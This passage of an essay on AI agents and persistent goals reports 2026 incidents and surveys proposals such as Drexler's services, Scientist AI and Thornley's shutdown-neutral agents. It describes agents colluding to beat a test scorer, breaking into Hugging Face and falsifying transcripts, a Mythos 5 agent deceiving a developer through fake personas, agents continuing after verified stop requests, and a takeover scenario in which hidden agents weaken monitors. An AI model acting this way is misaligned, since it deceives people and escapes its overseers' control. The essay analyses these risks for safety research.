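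So the wipe removed whatever plans the agents had made but not their tendency to find one another and work together. That was partly because the new agents were in the same kind of situation as the old ones, and probably also because of their training. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with each other in some settings, and Forlini quotes the company's finding that unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training". Cooperation would then be a learned tendency, like the travel assistant's preference for cheap seats. Combined with a large batch of similar tasks, that tendency was enough to produce a plan twice.

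This differs from the picture Byrnes or Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind, in which a lasting goal belongs to a particular AI. It is also a problem for the tool view, because people can't redirect a group by editing one agent's instructions. But every agent in the group had an ExploitGym task, so beating the scorer also served its own task. A much stronger test would be to let an agent with an unrelated job, such as booking a train, come across the message board. If it stopped booking the train to help, the group's goal would have displaced the one its user gave it. Some agents did share discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and 21 of the 100 that joined at the busiest time mentioned helping their peers or the group, but none of them had a job outside the test.

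### What six days could establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read. So they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

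The agents had also tampered with the evidence by falsifying entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to practise deceiving the scorer. Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they might have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and allowed it to quote no more than thirty snippets of the models' reasoning. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the findings. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

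The agreed scope matters more than any of this for a question about goals. The investigators weren't asked how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also saw transcripts only from agents that appeared to have used the board or joined the attack. The tens of thousands of others may never have found the board, may have had tasks they could solve, or may have seen the board and left. The report is therefore strong evidence of what these agents did once they were in contact, but much weaker evidence of how often such a group would form.

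### Cotra's warning and the flawed test

Separately from the joint report, METR investigator Ajeya Cotra has said that she thinks the incident was a major warning and might be the last clear one. Six months earlier, the known cases of cheating mostly involved a single agent that changed a test or opened a file it wasn't supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents ran research projects that continued after individual members had stopped. It seems to her that the July incident was over halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover.

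She describes a takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, which she expects them to be able to do within about six months. They would draw in newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company and then governments handed more of their work to AI, the hidden group could gain control of that work. She points out that the July agents hardly tried to hide from people, and that a later group might try to.

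Another explanation is that the test was mostly at fault. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI concluded that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of computing power to use on it. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among the hardest 22%. The models were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to give agents solvable problems, smaller computing budgets and a properly sealed environment.

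Impossible tasks explain why the agents started looking for a way to cheat, but not why so many took part in an attack they recognised as out of bounds. Impossible tasks also arise outside bad tests. People will ask a travel assistant for a seat on a train that is already full, without checking first.

Cotra's estimate also has a weakness, because it combines several measures of how close a takeover is, including how many agents cooperate, how deceptive they are, and how ambitious and long-range their goals are. The scale and the cooperation had clearly grown, but there is much less evidence of longer-range goals, since the agents were trying to pass a test that would finish that month. They would maintain a hidden operation for its own sake only if they had a goal that depended on what happened next year. They might still build one to pass some future test, as they broke into Hugging Face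 to pass this one, but they would have little reason to keep it going once the test was over. July's events are therefore better evidence for her forecast of agents' abilities than for her fears about their goals.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found similar behaviour later the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. To test the limits of what the models could do, the institute had given them internet access and had the developers' hacking filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

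In the worst incident, which took place between 25 and 28 July, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created several fake people to press a volunteer developer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The developer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

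According to the institute, the agent was trying to complete the exercise. Nobody had told it either to deceive anyone or not to. In some runs, much as in ExploitGym, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so flawed tests don't fully explain the behavior. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", but the comparison leaves out how persistently the agent pursued its goal after its first attempt failed.

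It isn't clear whether the agent knew its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which it judged that the software-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. If so, it was willing to deceive people it thought were characters in a test, which is less damning than knowingly deceiving strangers, though the developers received the same messages either way.

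The results also bear on the idea that running time and access make a system dangerous whatever its goals. All seven models had internet access, but they behaved differently. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and, by subtraction, went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. Access made the behaviour possible, but whether it happened depended heavily on the model. Ability may explain part of that difference, since a weaker model might fail to invent a convincing developer. The nine runs also weren't independent, because later agents sometimes built on what an earlier one had done.

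One Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and included accounts and instructions for using them. Later agents found and used these. The model came from a different developer and the test from a different organisation, so handing work on to other agents isn't unique to OpenAI's research model. As with ExploitGym, though, the agents that picked up the work already had the same task. The institute gives no indication that any of them kept pursuing the challenge after it ended.

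### A full Pilates class

These incidents all happened in hacking tests, where people had told the agents to break into something. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed also happened in hacking tests, as did one by a Meta model that Meta reported on 5 August. Agents that spend days on hacking problems are more likely than most other agents to solve their other problems by hacking.

Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an AI agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, reserved a place further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's booking to move him up the waiting list. The account is weak evidence because it is second-hand and gives no details of the agent's instructions or how long it worked. If it is accurate, the man supplied the goal, and there is no sign that the agent had any further goal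 once he had his place. Schneier imagines the same thing happening with a full flight.

As in ExploitGym, the agent couldn't get what its user wanted by permitted means. This incident involved no swarm or research model, and the harm was that a stranger missed a class. An always-active agent with a standing instruction to "get me into Pilates every week" would meet the same obstacle whenever the class filled up. Its goal would be persistent, but its user could still delete that goal if he found out how the agent was getting him in.

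People apparently intended the harm in a July cyberattack on Taiwanese government agencies. Security researchers described a "near-autonomous" operation in which several AI agents looked for weaknesses and changed tactics when blocked. The authorities say they contained the attack. The agents were persistent in the behavioural sense, but they needed no goals of their own because their operators had supplied harmful ones.

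## Whether the same work can be done without persistent goals

The agents in the Taiwan attack kept working towards goals that their operators had supplied. Companies might be able to build useful always-active services in the same way, with no lasting goal inside the AI. If so, capable AI wouldn't have to have dangerous goals of its own, and such goals would arise only if developers chose to build an agent with them or failed to avoid it. Some proposals replace the agent with something more limited, while others keep the agent but remove its incentive to keep running.

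### Services that finish

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that researchers picture advanced AI as a single mind with a goal because they borrowed the picture from models of human decision makers. He starts instead from the tasks AI systems perform. In his model, developers build a growing collection of AI services, including services that create new services. The collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. Agents would be one product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

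Sotala (2020) defines a service as delivering a limited result using limited resources in limited time. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about history, engineering and science, but it would still qualify because the limits apply to the job, not to the system's knowledge.

A travel assistant built this way might consist of three services. The first reads the day's fares and then shuts down. The second ranks the fares by the preferences the user has saved in the settings, and the third fills in the booking form for the fare the user picks. A timer starts the process again the next morning. The user gets continuous service for years, though no part runs for more than a few minutes at a time. Only the saved preferences persist between runs, and the user can delete them.

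This design gives up some flexibility. If a ferry stops running, no single service is responsible for rearranging the trip, so a person or a planning service has to do it. Drexler thinks that planning can itself be a bounded task and that human oversight often improves the result.

No single experiment can test the whole model, but the July attack on Hugging Face is relevant because a goal passed between agents that each had one task and a limited budget. Drexler expects collusion between AI systems to be fragile and easy to disrupt, yet after OpenAI erased the agents' messages, new agents were soon cooperating again. Most of the agents were copies of one model, which probably made cooperation easier than it would be among varied services. A developer could also block the channels between services. But limiting each service doesn't guarantee that the combined system will be limited, and Drexler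 says more study is needed on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging from services.

The definition is also looser than it seems, because it includes agents trained with reinforcement learning in separate episodes. Carlsmith's work on scheming suggests that a model can finish every episode on time and still have a goal that extends beyond the episode.

### Gwern's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be content with AI that only advises. He defines a tool AI as one that computes answers and leaves every action to a person, and he gives two reasons why agents will beat it.

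One is economic. People want to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. A person who has to approve each step also slows the process down, and the cost of the delay grows as the AI gets faster. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes, and s is how many times faster the AI's share becomes. If the person takes half the time, an AI that works ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. Without the person, the AI that works ten times faster would make the process twenty times faster than it was originally.

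People may also stop adding anything useful. When human chess players first worked with programs, the humans chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, they were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a system that only studies recordings of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. An arm that can try things can improve on its best attempt. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose just to answer questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

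The first argument has held up well, since companies now sell agents and customers use them. Language models complicate the second because they learned much of what they know by predicting existing text, although developers now use reinforcement learning to make them better at acting.

Both arguments are about the value of acting, and hardly any of Gwern's examples needs a goal that outlasts the task. AlphaGo's goal, for example, ended with each game. A fare service that can try ten websites before reporting back gets most of the advantages he describes, and it still stops when it finishes. So his essay is a strong objection to AI that only gives advice, but a much weaker objection to Drexler's services, since some of those services can be agents.

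*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being made into an agent. Suppose a user asks an AI for the best plan for a year of cheap travel. The AI is one of the most useful resources the user has, so the best plan may be to let it watch the fares and book the tickets itself. The tool could recommend this without wanting to become an agent. The user can say no, but would have to turn down the cheapest option.

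### An AI that predicts and doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an AI that isn't an agent, called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions and would report how uncertain it was. If a user asked whether a fare to Lisbon would fall by Friday, it might give a probability of 70%. It wouldn't buy the ticket, and it wouldn't prefer one answer to another because of what the user might do next.

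The researchers want to use the Scientist AI to speed up science, including AI safety research, and as a guardrail for agents that other people build. For example, an AI travel agent might propose sending a passport scan to an unfamiliar address. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and an ordinary program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a fixed limit. This arrangement could run all day.

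An AI that only answers questions could serve as a guardrail on a separate agent, but this would limit how the agent pursues its persistent goal without removing the goal. The guardrail would also have to judge whole sequences of actions, because OpenAI's experience with a long-running model showed that acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. Used alone, an AI that only answers questions would lack the economic advantage of agents that Gwern describes, since people would still have to act on its answers.

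Prediction can also affect the world. Gwern points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on, because drivers follow its directions. A forecaster scored on whether its forecasts come true could raise its score by making self-fulfilling ones. Developers could reduce this incentive by training it only on events its forecasts couldn't have influenced.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. The paper is a research plan, so the claim that such a system would stay free of goals as it became more capable needs testing on a large working version.

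### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) would allow some kinds of agents but not others. He defines AGI by autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth), and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He thinks people can manage systems that are high in one or two of these, but that systems that match or exceed the most capable humans in all three could replace people entirely.

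Under his proposal, a company could sell an assistant that booked flights on its own but could do nothing else, or a brilliant general adviser that waited for instructions. It couldn't sell a single system that ran the user's finances, wrote software and negotiated contracts unsupervised at a superhuman level. Companies could still combine tools, as long as people oversaw the combination.

To enforce this, Aguirre would have governments track the computing power used for AI and cap how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems could get legal protection from this liability. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised AI chips.

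The proposal gives up general-purpose autonomous agents at the highest level of ability, and the companies selling Dots and Muse are moving toward such agents. It would also rule out a system with all three properties even if its only goals were ones it had been given. Aguirre accepts this because he thinks that concentrated power, mass automation and an arms race would be dangerous even if AI reliably did what people wanted.

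His three properties are matters of degree, so regulators would have to decide how much autonomy is too much. Computing power is easier to measure but an imperfect substitute, because better methods get more ability from the same number of chips. A cap on speed would do little about a modest agent that pursued a harmful goal for ten years. Laboratory experiments cannot settle whether governments would agree to the caps and keep to them.

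### Corrigibility

Other researchers accept that people will build capable general agents and ask how to make them easy to stop. The older name for this is corrigibility, which Nate Soares and three co-authors introduced in a 2015 paper. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates their four conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

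It is easy to write down a goal that makes an agent accept shutdown, but hard to find one that also leaves it useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a design from 2016 in which the agent gets a negative score in every state except being off, where it gets zero. The agent therefore turns itself off as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but useless.

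A designer might instead try to make the agent value stopping and continuing equally, but almost any news will upset that balance. Suppose a travel assistant values both at £50. If tomorrow's fares drop by £1, continuing is worth £51 and the assistant has a reason to resist shutdown. If they rise by £1, continuing is worth £49 and the assistant has a reason to seek shutdown.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

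Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, avoids this problem by dropping the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. The assistant in the last example has complete preferences, meaning that whenever it is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to either makes it prefer that one. Thornley gives the example of someone whose preferences are incomplete and who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips makes the mint better, but the person still can't choose between it and pistachio.

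He proposes training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but not between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is roughly the whole life of an agent, from start to shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always picks that option and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

Suppose the travel assistant will be shut down on either day 5 or day 10. If it can save £30 or £50 by day 5, it picks £50. If it can save £60 or £100 by day 10, it picks £100. But if it must choose between saving £50 with shutdown on day 5 and saving £100 with shutdown on day 10, it chooses at random, and would still do so if the £100 were £1,000.

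Now suppose the assistant can hide its off switch. Hiding it takes effort that would otherwise save £10, but cuts the chance of shutdown on day 5 from 80% to 20%.

| | Saved if shut down on day 5 | Saved if shut down on day 10 | Chance of shutdown on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | £50 | £100 | 80% |
| Hide the switch | £40 | £90 | 20% |

An assistant that maximised its expected savings would hide the switch. Leaving it alone would save an average of 0.8 × £50 + 0.2 × £100 = £60, and hiding it would save an average of 0.2 × £40 + 0.8 × £90 = £80. Thornley's assistant ignores the chances in the last column. Leaving the switch alone saves more whether shutdown comes on day 5 or day 10, so it does that. Thornley proves that his condition, together with some others, leads to this behaviour. In terms of the earlier inequality, extra hours of operation are worth nothing to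 this agent, so it won't give up anything to get them.

The design doesn't depend on the agent having good goals. In Thornley's example, even an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible wouldn't use resources to avoid shutdown. He presents his proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. He expects it to be easier to train than good goals or that aversion, because a developer can measure how long a run lasted. It is harder to judge whether an assistant avoided shutdown by pleasing its user or by manipulating them.

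The table also shows that the assistant would hide the switch if doing so freed up computing power and saved more money on both days. If hiding it took no resources and changed nothing else, the rule wouldn't determine whether to hide it. The assistant could also do a lot of harm before anyone decided to switch it off. The design removes one important reason to resist shutdown, but it covers much less than the four conditions for corrigibility.

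### Tests of the design

To train such an agent, developers put it in the same situation many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. The reward for a trajectory length shrinks each time the agent picks it. With a factor of 0.9, a length the agent had already chosen three times would earn 0.9³, or 73%, of the reward for an unused length. The agent earns the most by varying the length, and since it can't remember its earlier choices, it has to do so at random.

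Researchers measure the result in two ways. Neutrality is

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent ends up with a run of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the same length 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose.

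In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. (2025) tried the method on simple agents that move around small grids. The agents learned to score well on both neutrality and usefulness. Cullen and colleagues (2026) then tried it on neural-network agents that collected coins on grids where a button delayed shutdown. On unfamiliar grids, these agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, compared with 0 for conventionally trained agents, and were also somewhat more useful.

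The same team trained four fairly small language models on written choices, then gave them problems much like the one with the off switch. A model could make a delay in shutdown more likely, but only by accepting a lower score for its work no matter when shutdown came. Compared with ordinary training, this training reduced the share of answers that made this trade by 5 to 20 percentage points, but the four models still made it in 66% to 93% of their answers. The effect was larger when there was less to gain from delaying shutdown. The method made the models more neutral about when they were shut down, but they were still far from neutral, and the test used written questions about shutdown rather than an actual shutdown in the middle of a job.

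### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the design imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He imagines a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent presses the button and collects two coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time and otherwise collects one coin. The neutral agent would still press it only half the time even if the extra steps let it collect a thousand coins. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same game length.

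The objection matters less when a person decides how long a service runs. If a user wants fares checked every morning for a year, the timer can start the assistant 365 times, and the assistant needn't care whether there will be another run. But an assistant whose cloud subscription was about to lapse might not make the effort to renew it, so a person or an ordinary program would have to. Thornley argues that neutral agents would still be useful in practice. The grid tests can't confirm this, because their measure of usefulness leaves out the loss that Thorstad describes.

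Another objection is that agents with incomplete preferences are open to exploitation. Someone could offer the assistant a swap from a ten-day run saving £100 to a five-day run saving £50, and then to a ten-day run saving £90. Because it has no preference against either swap, it could accept both and end up £10 worse off. A capable agent might notice this and complete its preferences to protect itself, which would bring back the reason to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any final swap that left it worse off than when it started. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but engineers only need to be able to build an agent that does it.

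Thorstad also doubts that agents need such special preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when asked. A request to stop would be evidence that something was going wrong, which should matter to any agent that cares about the results. The argument depends on the agent caring about what people want, and Thornley designed his proposal for agents that might not care.

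### How often ordinary agents stop

If ordinary training already produced agents that always stopped when told, there would be little reason to accept any safety tax. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models by replaying recorded jobs up to some point and then inserting a request to stop. Two sets of jobs came from benchmarks and one from real sessions with software developers. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the person in charge.

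Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on anyway, often with the explanation that the task came first or was nearly finished.

Without the signature check, failures were much more common, reaching 47.5% for Qwen and 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 on one benchmark. Many of these models may reasonably have suspected a trick. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so developers need a way to prove who sent a stop request, as well as an agent that will obey it.

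In all three sets of jobs, agents resisted least, of the six kinds of request, when told that the task had been cancelled. This is expected of agents with supplied goals, since cancelling the task leaves them nothing to finish. An agent with a persistent goal would still have had a reason to continue. But as with other shutdown tests, an agent willing to wait to pursue such a goal could have passed by stopping every time.

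### Agents that nobody can test safely

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two co-authors cited that weakness of testing as a reason for a ban. The article concerns long-term planning agents, which choose plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period. These include agents trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward far into the future.

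They argued that a test of a very capable agent of this kind is itself dangerous if it gives the agent a real chance to escape human control. If the test gives no such chance, an agent that recognises this can behave well until it gets one, so its good behaviour shows very little. They concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them.

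The dilemma leaves out tests in which the agent has no real chance to escape but believes it does. Testers can still run these on today's models, which sometimes misjudge what is real. Mythos 5, for example, seems to have treated real developers as part of an exercise. Researchers can also examine a model's internals, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on its behavior. Both methods may get harder as models improve, so the argument is much stronger for future agents than for present ones. But it doesn't establish where regulators should draw the line, and they would have to draw it without the tests that would normally help them.

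The ban's scope is also unclear. A dot can look for business leads for months, but may do so through many short runs that start from a standing instruction. A ban based on running time would cover it, along with a harmless fare checker, but would miss a chatbot with a lasting goal. A ban based on how far ahead developers train a system to plan would better target the danger Cohen and his co-authors describe, but it would be harder to enforce because inspectors would need to see how companies train their models.

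### What customers are paying for

People are evidently willing to try the always-active products of 2026, which offer continuous service and let users supply standing goals, but this doesn't show that they want goals they can't change. A travel assistant trained to prefer cheap fares does no better than one that follows a preference in the user's settings as long as the user wants cheap fares, and it does worse once the user asks for comfort.

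Customers therefore have good reason to avoid assistants that have acquired goals conflicting with their own, but they may not be able to tell which assistants have them. They are also likely to reward other traits that bring agents closer to what Gwern predicted, such as asking for permission less often, which OpenAI already presents as an improvement in dots.

Drexler expects competition to give companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This fits current products, whose users set the goals and approve the purchases. Growiec predicts the opposite, describing a company with an automated chief executive. We can't tell which prediction is right from sales of personal assistants, because these products do tasks like booking tables and finding leads rather than running firms.

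The best evidence that the market might reward something closer to persistent goals comes from an older product, YouTube's recommendation system. Gwern describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. Users hadn't asked for this change, but one of the new system's developers called it YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years.

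The maker of an always-active assistant could do something similar by training it on whether users renew their subscriptions a year later. Each training episode would then last a year, and training could favour an assistant that spent months winning its user's trust. Shah doubts that models will develop long-range goals because they are trained over short horizons. That reason would not apply to this assistant, even though its users would be paying only for good service.
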